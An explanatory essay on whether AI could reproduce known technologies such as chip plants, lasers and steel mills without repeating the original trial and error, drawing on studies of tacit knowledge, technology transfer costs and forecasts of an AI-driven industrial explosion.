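# Can AI reproduce known technologies without repeating the experiments that first produced them?

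## The question and why forecasters ask it

People who make a technology work for the first time learn mostly by trial and error. Anyone who copies it later has an advantage, because others have already found out what doesn't work. The size of that advantage matters in forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI). An AI that had read everything engineers ever wrote down might rebuild a good part of modern industry with few experiments of its own. But much of what keeps a factory running may never have been written down.

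A *known technology* is one that someone has already made work, even if the people trying to copy it don't have the full record of how. *First-time development* means making a technology work when nobody has done so before. *Reproduction* means making a known technology work again, with different people or in a different place.

Suppose someone gives an AI the world's technical literature, a building site, a large budget and enough workers or robots to carry out its instructions, and asks it to build a factory that makes working chips. How much of what it needs to know could the AI learn from the literature, and how much would it have to work out by experiment?

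The AI could learn the physics of transistors, the chemistry of etching and the general order of the steps from textbooks, papers and patents. It would not have to reinvent the machines that print the finest patterns, since the Dutch firm ASML sells them. But it would not find in any publication the exact combination of settings that produces good chips with its particular machines and chemicals, in its particular building.

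An engineer who builds AI tools for a Samsung chip plant in the United States describes that missing part in *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A wafer, the silicon disc that carries the chips, passes through thousands of interacting steps, so a changed setting at step 50 may cause a defect at step 350. Sensors miss some of the causes, and some faults don't appear until the plant runs a thousand wafers a day. So the staff run wafers, study the failures, adjust and run again, and a single pass from bare silicon to finished wafer can take months. The engineer estimates that this work takes one to two years, and expects AI to speed up the analysis between runs but not the runs themselves.

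This is one engineer's judgement. The engineer claims 70 to 80 percent confidence in the analysis of bottlenecks and wrote the post with heavy use of an AI model. The one-to-two-year figure also comes from leading-edge plants, which are working out a process for the first time, so it may be weak evidence about a plant that copies an existing one.

TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that is the main producer of advanced AI chips, is a better guide for a copier. It announced its American plants in 2020 (Chen, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, 2026). The first, in Arizona, began mass production in the fourth quarter of 2024, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Arizona project proceeds well but faces water, labor challenges* (2026), and a Taiwanese official who visited the site said the smooth trial run had surprised the company. In The Korea Times' *TSMC expects 'strong, multi-year'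 demand for AI chips* (2026), TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, says the plant's yield, the share of its chips that work, is "as good as" that of the flagship plant in Taiwan. He gives no number, and he has a strong incentive to present the results favorably.

Huang also says that the newest processes start up in Taiwan because research and factory staff have to work closely together at that stage. TSMC considers moving a process abroad only once it is stable, so Arizona received its process after the worst of the trial and error was over. The roughly four years between announcement and production are a poor measure of how much trial and error remained, since they include construction, and the shortages the company complains of are of construction workers, water and visas. However, TSMC was copying its own process with its own files and engineers, and an AI with only the published literature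 would have much less to work from.

### Four jobs that trial and error does

"Trial and error" is a loose name for several kinds of work, and a copier escapes some of them much more easily than others.

One job of the original experiments is to show that a thing is possible at all. Before there is a working example, people can spend years on something that physics or cost rules out. Someone copying a chip needs no documents to know it can be made, because working ones are already on sale. Calculation can sometimes show in advance that a thing is possible. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) notes that in 1903, 41 years before a rocket reached space, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky worked out that liquid fuels could drive a rocket fast enough for space travel and that gunpowder could not.

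Then somebody has to find a design by working out which materials, layouts and sequences of steps work. People usually have this search in mind when they talk about invention, and most of what the searchers try fails. Someone copying the technology can use the result as far as documents describe it or the product reveals it. The design of a product is often easier to recover than the design of the process used to make it. For example, someone who takes a finished chip apart can see the pattern of its layers, but learns much less about the temperatures, gases and timings that produced them.

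*Tuning* means the trials needed to make a known design or process work with particular machines, materials and surroundings. Even the original maker can have trouble copying its own work. Intel (1998) describes what its staff called the "Intel U", a predictable fall and recovery in yield whenever the company moved a new technology or product from development into manufacturing. Yield fell even though Intel had all its own records. Intel says it ended the problem with a policy named Copy EXACTLY!, under which the production plant duplicated the development plant's process flow, equipment, suppliers, clean room, plumbing and training methods. Intel still transfers new processes "identically from a central development fab" to its other plants (a "fab" is a chip factory).

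Copy EXACTLY! removed the differences between the two plants until there was little left to tune, rather than making anyone better at tuning. An AI could do the same where it can buy the same machines from the same suppliers. If it has to use other machines or materials, there will again be differences to tune for, and it will have to run trials to do so.

The remaining job is checking the finished product. A yield of 70 percent means that 30 chips in a hundred fail, and the maker has to test them to find out which 30. An earlier maker's results can't show whether a particular new chip works. The copier does inherit the list of tests and the values that count as a pass, which is a real saving, but some of the tests take as long as they did for the original maker. The Samsung engineer mentions equipment that has to run for weeks or months before certain faults appear, and those faults will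 take about as long to appear in a copy.

In a chip plant, tuning and checking happen together, because engineers use the failed chips to work out what to adjust. It still helps to consider them separately. Someone who claims that AI can skip the experiments may be right about the search for a design but wrong about tuning. Anyone who replies that "you always have to test" may be right about checking without having addressed the search.

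### The argument for quick copying

The argument depends on what has been recorded, and people who study technology divide knowledge on that basis. *Codified knowledge* is knowledge that someone has recorded in text, drawings, data or code that others can use. *Tacit knowledge* is knowledge that practitioners use but have not recorded or cannot record.

With those terms the optimistic case goes like this:

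1. Most of the cost of first-time development is search.
2. The results of the search are on record, or a copier can recover them.
3. A capable AI can absorb those results and apply them.
4. The tuning that remains is small or quick.

So reproduction needs little trial and error.

The argument has a gap because none of its premises is about checking. To reach the conclusion, one must either add the premise that checking also takes little time and money, or define "trial and error" as only the trials that teach the maker something new. Either change seems reasonable for most factory goods, but less so for products that are slow to test.

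The claim that search accounts for most of the cost will hold for some technologies and not for others. It fits chips less well, because the one to two years in the Samsung engineer's account go into raising yield after the design is settled. If much of the original cost was tuning, knowing the result of the search saves less.

Some results are on record only inside the companies that produced them. A firm like TSMC presumably has most of its process settings in writing, in files that outsiders never see. This knowledge is secret but not tacit, so an AI working for TSMC could read it, while an AI working for a newcomer would have to buy the files, steal them, or work the settings out again. The Samsung engineer complains that secrecy also hinders forecasting, because much of the relevant information belongs to companies with a commercial interest in keeping it to themselves.

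Forecasters mostly make assumptions about what a capable AI could absorb and apply. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) asks what would follow if artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. He defines AGI as AI that can do the work humans can do at a competitive cost, and says current systems are not close to it. This approach is legitimate, but it leaves open whether "the work humans can do" includes the parts that humans learned on the job and never wrote down.

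Two challenges to the argument matter most. The first is that records leave out know-how. Cosmos Institute's *Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?* quotes the sociologist Harry Collins, who holds that all knowledge consists in part of tacit rules which "may be impossible to formulate in principle". Many scholars agree with him, though the point is not settled. If he is right, adding more records will not supply the missing know-how. The challenge is stronger if much industrial skill comes from *learning by doing*, which is improvement through production rather than separate research. A newcomer may then have to produce for a while before it becomes competent, however much it has read.

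The second challenge is that if copying were easy, poorer countries should have caught up with richer ones by now. The *technological frontier* is the best technology in use anywhere at a given time, and *catch-up growth* is the fast growth of a poorer economy that adopts technology already in use at the frontier. Countries have been copying from the frontier for two centuries, with the designs already found and many of them in print. Even the successful ones took decades, and others have hardly caught up at all. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), output per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today.

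On its own, the comparison with Mali proves little about trial and error. A country can fail to copy a steel mill because it lacks the money, power supply, schools or peace to build one, and an AI with robots might get round several of those obstacles. The fast cases are harder to interpret. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about AI and explosive growth, the sceptical side grants that growth has sometimes reached double digits, but observes that people do not usually credit the rapid catch-up of the Asian "tiger" economies to a sudden influx of intelligence. This could mean that intelligence was never the scarce ingredient, so adding more will disappoint, or that nobody has yet tried such an influx. The growth record alone isn't enough to tell which reading is right; that depends on what specifically held the copiers up.

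### Forecasts that rest on copying

Some striking forecasts depend on this question. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which Forethought labels a rough research note, estimates that if AI thinking becomes cheap and abundant, the world's stock of robots would double in about a year even with today's physical technology. Binder estimates a similar doubling time for the output of a fully automated economy, using the US government's tables of what each industry buys from every other. He points out that his result doesn't depend on whether new ideas are getting harder to find, because the calculation "assumes no research at all".

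The restriction to existing methods is deliberate. *Part 4* of Binder's longer series on the subject, *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, explains that methods which have run at scale are known to be physically realizable, so nobody can object that the machines might not work. This is a cautious choice, and it does protect the forecast against doubts about invention. It also puts the whole weight on reproduction. For output to double and double again, somebody or something has to build the same steel mills, machine works and chip plants many times over, on new sites, with machines in the place of the people who ran the originals. (One piece of first-time development does enter as an assumption. In a reply to a reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, Binder says he takes the research needed to create the AI and robot workers as already done.)

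The time each copy takes to tune therefore matters a good deal, because a plant in start-up ties up machinery that produces nothing, and the faster the rest of the economy grows, the more that waiting costs. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* gives nineteen industries, including chipmaking, oil refining and cement, a separate delay between the end of building and useful production. It assumes that AI would cut these delays by a factor of about three. It also sets a minimum for the lags in its model to account for processes that no intelligence could speed up, such as "fab yield curves" and the hardening of concrete.

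The yield curve differs from the other items in that group. Concrete hardens at much the same speed for everybody, but Intel's experience suggests that a new plant's yield depends on how closely it copies the old one. If so, the floor might be lower than Binder assumes for an exact copy, and higher for a plant that has to use different equipment. The factor of three is also an assumption about what AI would achieve, and nobody has measured it.

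*Part 3* also depends on reproduction in a less obvious way. Older plants used more labour and less machinery, which would suit an economy where robot labour is cheap, so Binder has his model use, for each of 97 kinds of goods, the cheapest method in use in 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017. The 1947 tables record what the steel industry bought, and so roughly how much ore, power and equipment went into its steel. They don't record how the crews ran the mills, and most of those people are dead. An AI reviving such a mill would have to reproduce the technology without the people who practised it, and how well it could do so depends almost entirely on what they left in writing.

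People disagree about whether tuning chip plants could hold back the whole economy. A reader of *Part 1* suggested that doubling the output of the most advanced chips every year with current technology might be the main bottleneck. Binder answered that chip production is a small share of the physical capital required, and that a growing economy can make up for long lead times by expanding the sector. The reader was not convinced that money could expand such a complex industry that much. Binder's answer is reasonable if tuning a new plant takes a predictable amount of time, because companies can then start more plants earlier. It is weaker if every plant has new problems, which is roughly what the Samsung engineer says happens.

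Epoch AI says that people have thought hard about how capable AIs might become, but much less about how hard particular technologies are to build. It proposes that researchers choose one technology, state their assumptions about the AI, and then estimate the time or resources the AI would need to build it. Epoch AI has nanotechnology and star-encircling solar collectors in mind, and neither has an existing version to copy. The procedure would work better for a chip plant or a steel mill, because the estimate could start from plants that people have already copied.

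## How copying differs from inventing

How much a copier actually saves depends on what it starts with and how well it can tell why an attempt failed. The argument for quick copying assumes that most of the cost of first-time development is searching for what works, in which case a copier should save most of that cost.

Early aircraft show how copying can save experiments. Bessen, in *The Two Faces of Innovation*, describes an international network of tinkerers who exchanged information about designs and experiments before the first large public flights in 1908. By that year people had worked out the best wing shape, the propeller design, the need for control along three axes, the rudder, the tail and the use of light internal combustion engines. Someone who started building aircraft in 1909 already knew that a heavier-than-air machine could fly, and could ignore the designs that had crashed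 or never left the ground.

The newcomer of 1909 also saved the expense of choosing between designs that might all have worked. An inventor has to spend money comparing them, but a copier can use the one that everybody uses, along with any mistake made in choosing it.

### What the copier starts with

Copiers start from very different positions. From worst to best, they are:

1. *Only knowing that it exists.* Someone who read about the 1908 flights in a newspaper knew that flight was possible and not much else.
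2. *Having a sample.* The copier can measure the thing and take it apart. Eden, Levitas and Martinez, who reviewed research on how multinational companies produce and transfer technology, note that ordinary trade in finished goods makes this possible without any help from the maker. Some samples give away much more than a finished chip does. The economist Mansfield, in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, reports that without patents a rival could often work out the composition of a new drug and start making it quickly and fairly cheaply.
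3. *Having drawings.* The copier knows the parts, dimensions and materials of the product, but not necessarily how to make it. Even blueprints can omit information that nobody identified or could easily express, according to Kogut and Zander (2003), in *Knowledge of the firm and the evolutionary theory of the multinational corporation*.
4. *Having the full process record.* Manuals, settings and test results tell the copier what the original maker did at each step, apart from the know-how that nobody wrote down.
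5. *Having the original team.* People who have run the process can answer questions and notice mistakes. When firms transferred aircraft technology to Japan, Kogut and Zander note, they sent engineers and workers to the new site.

An AI that has read everything in print falls at different places on this list for different technologies. For an old and common technology it may have drawings and a good part of the process record, while for a new one it may have a sample and some patents. Bessen gives a reason to expect this pattern. Writing technical knowledge down in a form that strangers can use costs money, and in his model it pays only when the market is large enough to recover the cost. An AI should therefore find more usable documentation for ordinary steel mills than for a specialist product with three customers.

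People can also build knowledge into machines. The Draper Company's automatic loom of 1895 reduced what weavers had to learn, and Bessen says it became the standard in new mills in the American South, which had few experienced textile workers. If copiers can buy a machine like that, they don't need to know everything its designers knew.

### How gaps and feedback multiply

Simple arithmetic shows how much these starting points matter. Suppose a process has five stages, each with 20 possible settings, only one of which works. A copier has the list of settings but doesn't know which are right, so it tries them in turn.

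If it can test each stage separately, it needs an average of 10.5 trials per stage, or 52.5 for all five, since the right setting is equally likely to be anywhere from first to twentieth in the order. If it can only test the finished product, it has to get all five stages right at once. There are 20 × 20 × 20 × 20 × 20 = 3.2 million combinations, and on average it will try about 1.6 million of them before one works.

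A record changes these numbers enormously, even when it is incomplete:

| What the copier knows | Average trials, testing each stage | Average trials, testing only the finished product |
|---|---|---|
| Only the list of settings | 52.5 | about 1.6 million |
| The right setting for four stages | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Two possible settings for every stage | 7.5 | 16.5 |

If a record gives the exact settings for four stages, the copier has to search only the fifth, which takes 10.5 trials on average whether it tests each stage or only the finished product. If the record instead narrows each of the five stages to two settings, 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations remain. Finding the right one takes 16.5 trials on average if the copier can test only the finished product, but 7.5 if it can test each stage, which is fewer than the first record requires. The amount of trial and error that remains therefore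 depends on both the gaps in the record and the quality of the feedback.

Errors in the record are worse than gaps. Suppose the copier can only test the finished product, and its record omits one stage and gives the wrong setting for another. It will try all 20 settings of the missing stage and fail every time. Even if it then guesses that exactly one entry is wrong, it has 1,520 combinations left to try, so the whole search takes about 780 trials on average. If the record had left both stages blank, the search would have taken about 200.

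Knowing that a technology is possible gives a copier reason to keep searching after many failures. In the same example, suppose an inventor thinks there is a 50% chance that one of the 3.2 million combinations works. After trying half of them without success, the inventor should lower that estimate to one in three, and might reasonably give up. After the same failures, a copier still knows that a working combination exists and, if the list of settings is complete, that it is in the untried half.

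Real processes can be easier or harder to copy than the example. Products are seldom simply good or bad, and if the yield rises a little with each stage the copier gets right, the copier can change one stage at a time and measure the yield. The search then takes about 50 trials again, even though the copier tests only the finished product. But stages may also interact, as they do in a chip plant, and then the copier can't finish one stage before moving on to the next.

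Good feedback also takes work. In *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving*, von Hippel (1994) describes his study with Tyre of 27 failures in machines that assemble circuit boards. Engineers traveled between the factory and the development lab, two to three hours apart by car, about twice per problem on average and as many as seven times. None of the information they found useful was very hard to send, but nobody could tell which information the lab needed without trial and error. An AI with sensors throughout the factory would make the trips unnecessary, but a person or machine would still have to run the tests.

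A copier can save time by running trials in parallel, even if it runs more of them. If each trial takes two months, 16.5 trials in a row take almost three years. A copier with enough money to run all 32 combinations at once has its answer in two months, using about twice as many trials. Parallel trials don't help with 1.6 million combinations, so rich copiers gain most from them when the record has already narrowed the choice.

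### What copying has cost

In 1981 the economists Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner published figures on copying 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. They picked major firms in the northeastern United States more or less at random, then products those firms had recently introduced. Rivals had already copied 34 of the products, so the figures for those come from experience. The figures for the other 14 come from detailed estimates by the firm that had introduced the product. The researchers counted only legal copying.

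On average, copying a product cost about 65 percent as much as inventing it and took about 70 percent as long. But for about half of the products, copying cost either less than 40 percent or more than 90 percent as much as inventing, and about one in seven cost at least as much to copy as to invent. Mansfield attributes a substantial share of those expensive cases to the innovator's technical lead. Making related products had often given the innovator know-how that patents don't disclose and rivals couldn't easily get.

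The 35 percent saving may understate how much development work a copier avoids, because Mansfield's costs include everything up to the launch: research, specification, a prototype or pilot plant, factory and equipment, and the start-up of manufacturing and marketing. A copier needs a factory and a sales campaign just as the inventor did. Suppose, purely for illustration, that those items made up 40 percent of the inventor's cost and that the copier saved nothing on them. If the inventor spent 100 in total, 60 of it on development, the copier would spend 65, with 25 of it on development. The copier would then have saved nearly three-fifths of the development cost, which fits the premise that most of the cost is search much better than the overall saving of 35 percent does.

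So the 65 percent figure is a poor estimate of how many experiments remain. It does rule out copying being nearly free for a firm working from the outside. The copiers were presumably firms that already knew the industry, so a newcomer might have paid more. An AI might reduce the cost of the reading and the specification, but the study does not show what share of the total cost they made up.

Mansfield's copiers generally had no help from the inventor. Teece (1977), in *Technology transfer by multinational firms*, studied cooperative transfers, in which companies moved manufacturing technology from plants in one country to plants in another, and measured the resources needed to make them succeed. According to von Hippel, Teece's figures cover know-how about organisation, operations, quality control and manufacturing procedures, but not the knowledge contained in the equipment itself or in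 blueprints and specifications.

Across 26 projects (27 by Kogut and Zander's count), passing on and absorbing this know-how took between 2 and 59 percent of the total project cost, with an average of 19 percent. These percentages are shares of the transfer cost, not the original development cost, so they can't be compared with Mansfield's 65 percent. Even a copier with the documents and the original maker's cooperation still pays to learn, and this occasionally accounts for more than half of the project's cost.

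The cost also fell with each further transfer of the same technology, and with the recipient's experience. Kogut and Zander report the direction of this effect but not its size, which matters a lot for forecasts about AI. An economy that doubles by building the same plants would soon be on its hundredth transfer, and the average for Teece's projects would be a poor guide to its transfer costs. Kogut and Zander add that older technologies are often cheaper to transfer because people have documented them more fully.

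Speeding up a project also raises its cost. Teece (1977), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs*, found this in data on 20 foreign plants based on American technology. The increase was larger where the technology had not been in commercial use before. That would be expected if going faster means running more trials in parallel, since an unfamiliar technology leaves more combinations to try.

The technologies on sale to outsiders may mostly be the ones that are easy to write down or teach. Kogut and Zander studied 82 cases in which firms transferred the ability to manufacture Swedish innovations abroad. The harder a technology was to write down or teach, the more likely the firm was to transfer it to a wholly owned subsidiary. An AI that buys licences would therefore tend to get the well-documented technologies and have to work out more of the others itself.

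### An AI from 1875 and an AI rebuilding 1950

The cost figures compare copiers and inventors who had the same science. We can drop that condition by imagining a very good AI that has learned everything people knew in 1875 and nothing they discovered later. Could it invent what people have invented since?

A sceptic would answer that too much knowledge was missing in 1875. Nobody had discovered the electron or knew that DNA carries heredity, and scientists were still arguing about atoms. The transistor, invented in 1947, depends on solid-state physics that no book of 1875 contained. The AI might well have improved steam engines, metals and telegraph networks by recombining what was in its library. But it could not have written a list of stages and settings to work through for a transistor, like the one the copier had in the five-stage example.

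Its library would also have contained false claims. Many doctors still blamed disease on bad air, and mercury was a common prescription for syphilis. Without experiments, the AI would have had trouble telling these claims from true ones.

This is a good argument that invention needs new observations, but a weaker one about what AI can do. The people who discovered the electron started with much the same books. They got further because they ran experiments, and an AI with a laboratory might have got further too. Some discoveries may also have been easier than others to reach from what was known in 1875. Relativity, for example, is a less convincing case than the transistor, since Einstein began from Maxwell's equations of electricity and magnetism, which were already in print by then.

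Today's AI could rebuild the technology of 1950, including its jet engines, televisions, nuclear reactors and penicillin plants, without making any new discoveries. It would often understand more about why a process worked than the people who ran it in 1950. It would also have better instruments, so it could test many stages separately where the original makers had to wait for the finished product.

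An AI copying a known technology would face more ordinary problems than an inventor does. It might not know which heat treatment a supplier gave a certain alloy, or what the operators did when a furnace ran hot, and the supplier may have closed decades ago. It could avoid many of these problems if it only had to match what the machines of 1950 did, rather than build the same machines. For example, an AI that needs a working radio can use transistors instead of rediscovering how to make good vacuum tubes.

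### Between copying and inventing

Some projects are hard to classify as copying or inventing, such as making a known product from different materials. The existing product proves that people can make such a thing, but not that they can make it from the new material. The amount of extra search depends on how many stages of production the change disrupts. If it disrupts one of the five stages in the example, the copier needs 10.5 trials on average. If it disrupts two and the copier can only test the finished product, the average rises to about 200.

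Hybrid corn is a similar real case. Von Hippel cites work by Griliches on how experiment stations and seed companies developed it separately for each area, to suit the local soil, rainfall, growing season and insects. Growers couldn't simply take a successful hybrid from somewhere else. The general method was a known technology that breeders could use everywhere, but they still needed trials to develop each local variety.

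A rival who can't use a patented method has to find another way to make much the same product. When Mansfield and his colleagues asked firms how much a patent had added to the cost of copying, the median answer was 11 percent, but for prescription drugs it was about 30 percent. These figures suggest that using a different method often costs only a little more than copying the original. But avoiding a patent is a milder problem than lacking a material, because the firm can choose the easiest alternative, while a builder who can't get the right alloy has to use whatever is available.

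Running a known process at ten times the scale can cause new problems. A tank that holds ten times as much and has the same shape has only about 4.6 times as much wall. Each litre therefore has less than half as much wall through which to lose heat, so a reaction that stayed cool in the small tank may overheat in the large one. Engineers can calculate that effect in advance, but they need trials to find the effects that nobody thought to calculate. In that respect, the first large plant is first-time development, even though every step in it is familiar. A copier can avoid this by building ten tanks of the original size. Doing so gives up the savings from bigger equipment but requires reproducing only known technology, which is all that forecasts like Binder's assume.

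Nature makes some things that no engineer has made. These aren't known technologies, but they prove that the thing is possible, and they often come with plenty of samples. Birds proved that flight was possible and gave people many samples to study, yet the design people had arrived at by 1908 included a propeller, a vertical rudder and an internal combustion engine, none of which a bird has.

A natural sample is hard to copy because an organism grew it, using cells that engineers can't build. For example, certain bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia at everyday temperatures, while the standard industrial process needs great heat and pressure. Chemists have long been able to study these bacteria and know that the reaction can happen in mild conditions, but they still can't build a factory that does it. Sometimes the practical solution is to use the organism itself, as brewers do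 with yeast, though that isn't really copying.

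## Knowledge that the written record leaves out

The second premise of the argument for quick copying is that the results of the original search are on record, or that a copier can recover them. The best-known reason to doubt this comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher. Polanyi observed that people can pick out a familiar face among thousands but usually can't say how. He concluded that "we can know more than we can tell".

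Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) retell the second half of Polanyi's example in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*. A police Identikit is a set of drawn noses, mouths and hairlines from which a witness assembles a likeness. The witness can use the kit to show other people the face, but only by matching each drawing against a memory, and can't explain how the matching works.

Written instructions have the same weakness. An instruction to stop heating metal when it looks right, for example, helps only an operator who already knows how it should look. Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, cites the economic historian Joel Mokyr for the point that no set of instructions can be complete.

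The sociologist Harry Collins, in his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, divides tacit knowledge into three kinds:

- *Relational* tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but haven't. They may be keeping it secret, or not realise that anyone needs to hear it.
- *Somatic* tacit knowledge is in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle.
- *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a community, like the sense of what is normal to say in a language. People pick it up by living or working in the community.

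According to Chuma and colleagues' summary, Collins thinks that people can make relational tacit knowledge explicit and that machines can reproduce somatic tacit knowledge, but he expects collective tacit knowledge to stay out of reach for the foreseeable future. So even on his view, an AI could in principle acquire much of what the documents omit. The questions for anyone trying to reproduce a technology are how much it depends on each kind of knowledge and how hard that kind is to acquire.

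### Things that nobody had said

Collins began with the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that works at atmospheric pressure, which a Canadian defence laboratory announced in early 1970. Others had failed to build one because at that pressure electricity tends to jump through the gas in an arc instead of spreading evenly. The solution was small and fairly cheap, with equipment costing between £500 and £2,000. Someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

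For *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins located seven British laboratories that had built or were building the laser in the summer of 1971. He interviewed people at each, and later at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had come. It was easy to tell which laboratories had succeeded, because a laser either works or doesn't.

Nobody Harry Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory that had a working laser, or had taken on someone who had worked at one. Many failed after a first visit and had to go back.

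Scientists withheld some of the missing knowledge on purpose. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always proves you have done something, but is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". British university laboratories saw each other as competitors, and some answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing more.

Other details were missing because nobody saw that they mattered. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins explains that the wire between a large capacitor and the laser's top electrode had to be short. A long wire has too much inductance, so it resists sudden changes in current. A circuit diagram shows which parts to connect but not how long the wires should be, so people who had only the diagram naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench, and their lasers didn't work. Those who had seen a working laser built a metal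 frame to hold the capacitor up near the electrode.

The laboratories that supplied the information didn't fully understand the laser either. One builder had four contradictory theories of how it worked. For one model, the source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. One British laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make. Another filed them roughly to shape, and an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. Collins estimates that the first British laboratory could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to the other.

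This is good evidence that the early papers were inadequate, but it doesn't show that documents could never have been enough. The length of the wire takes one sentence to explain, and an AI that reads the interview will know about it. An AI that had never seen the interview might still have suspected that the wire's length mattered, because the effect of inductance on short pulses is textbook physics.

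The laser was also very new. Collins says he can't rule out that someone could build one from publications. By the time he wrote, a much more detailed article had appeared, with scale drawings and part numbers. An American laboratory was trying to follow it, and had started by telephoning its authors to check that the tolerances were right.

The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology tested published instructions on a larger scale. Its staff set out to repeat experiments from prominent cancer papers and to write a full protocol for each one before starting. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington et al., 2021) reports that not one of the planned experiments was described in enough detail in the original paper to design a protocol. The team had to ask the original authors for the missing details. Many helped a great deal, but many others gave no useful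 help or never replied. Even after reviewers had approved a protocol, the laboratories often had to change it once the work began.

That result is striking, but the cancer project had a stricter task than most copiers face. Its goal was to repeat the original experiments, whereas someone who wants a working product can use any procedure that produces one. Scientists also write papers mainly to convince other scientists of a finding, while factories write manuals because their staff have to run the process. An AI with a factory's files would therefore probably start with better instructions than the project had.

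Readers sometimes miss a crucial detail even when it is in print. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, describes measurements of sapphire's quality factor (Q), which indicates how long a crystal keeps ringing after someone sets it vibrating. Physicists in Moscow had reported values of up to 400 million. For about 20 years, nobody in the West got above roughly 50 million.

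In 1998 a team from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist then spent a week in Glasgow. Afterwards the team spent three weeks trying 20 ways of hanging the crystal he had left them, without success. The physicist later checked his notebooks and found that the crystal wasn't as good as he had said. He came back in June 1999 with another crystal, and after a week's work they measured a quality factor of more than 100 million. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

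By watching him, the team had learned to hang the crystal on a very short thread, grease the thread and keep making tiny adjustments for days. But the Moscow group's own book already mentioned that a film of fat was important, and suggested pork fat. It also had a diagram with a short thread, though a reader could easily take it for a sketch that wasn't to scale. An AI could have found both details in the book, but it would have had the same trouble telling which of the many details mattered. It might have got through the possibilities faster by testing them systematically. Success was also possible without personal contact, since an Australian group reported repeating the result independently, with a tungsten wire instead of silk.

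As Bessen's model predicts, much relational knowledge stays unwritten because writing it down wouldn't have been profitable. Rivalry gave the laser laboratories another reason to say little. AI could make documentation much cheaper, for example by interviewing every operator in a plant for as long as they were willing to talk. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) mentions studies in which language models already collect knowledge from a company's employees.

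Interviews work only while the experts are around. In Ide's economic model, novices acquire tacit knowledge by working beside experts. If automation moves novices away from the best experts, the best practices in the model spread more slowly, even if companies hire as many novices as before. Companies that use AI to replace junior staff may therefore end up with fewer experts to interview.

### Skills of the hand and eye

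Greasing the sapphire's thread took some physical skill. The crystal wobbled if there was too much grease, and the thread stuck and slipped if there was too little. One member of the Glasgow team couldn't say how much was right, but could see from the band of grease left on the crystal that there was slightly too little. The team also adopted the Moscow physicist's trick of running the thread behind an ear to pick up skin grease. This worked for some people but not others, so the team recorded in the laboratory notebook whose grease they had used.

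An AI could acquire a skill like this by having a robot practise by trial and error. It could also replace the skill with a measurement. People judge grease by eye because that is quicker than measuring it, but a camera could measure the width and thickness of the band, and the AI could relate those numbers to the results. Finding the right width and thickness would still take trials, after which any machine with the same equipment could use them.

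As with Draper's automatic loom, people copying a technology can sometimes buy a machine instead of learning the skill. By the time Collins published his laser study, two Canadian firms were manufacturing TEA lasers, and a British laboratory had bought one after failing to build its own.

The claims made for AI are most cautious about hands-on skill. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2025) argue that AI can already do mental work that nobody can reduce to rules. They say that a separate category, "Physical AI", may in the future be able to do manual work of that kind, such as construction. Much of the work of starting up a factory is manual work of this kind.

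### What a community knows

Of Collins's kinds of tacit knowledge, the collective kind is the hardest for an AI to acquire. Taber, reviewing the 2010 book, writes that Collins sees individuals as parasites that feed on knowledge located in society. An AI that learns from what people write can presumably acquire some of that knowledge too, but people dispute how much of it is ever written down.

Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, argue that the written record leaves out a crucial part of scientific knowledge. Collins once sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the standard design of their detectors. Its author was a physics professor, and one of the physicists called it professionally done. They all ignored it because they had never heard of the author or the journal, and they recognised the style of a familiar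 sort of crank. Physicists learn to make such judgements largely by talking to each other in closed groups, and Collins and Thorne say language models don't currently have access to those conversations.

An AI that can't tell a sound paper from a crank's will put wrong information into its plans for reproducing a technology. This matters because wrong information can lead to more trials than missing information.

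But Collins and Thorne mainly describe research that is still in progress. They say that scientists write down more of their tacit knowledge as a field matures, though never all of it, and that in the most settled fields people can apply the results without further argument. Most known technologies rest on settled science of this kind. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) also grants that neural-network AI could keep up with changing human knowledge by learning from the internet.

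Knowledge can also disappear with the community that holds it. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) drew on interviews with American weapons designers and on the history of several countries' programmes. They argue that designers relied on judgement they built up over years of work and learned from older colleagues. Countries that started later, some with information about earlier programmes, still had to do much of the learning themselves. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that if all the designers retired without training successors, the world would lose part of the technology, and anyone who wanted it back would have to reinvent that part.

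Several countries also developed the weapons without the original teams, so such a loss isn't final. Missing tacit knowledge made their work slower and more expensive but did not stop it.

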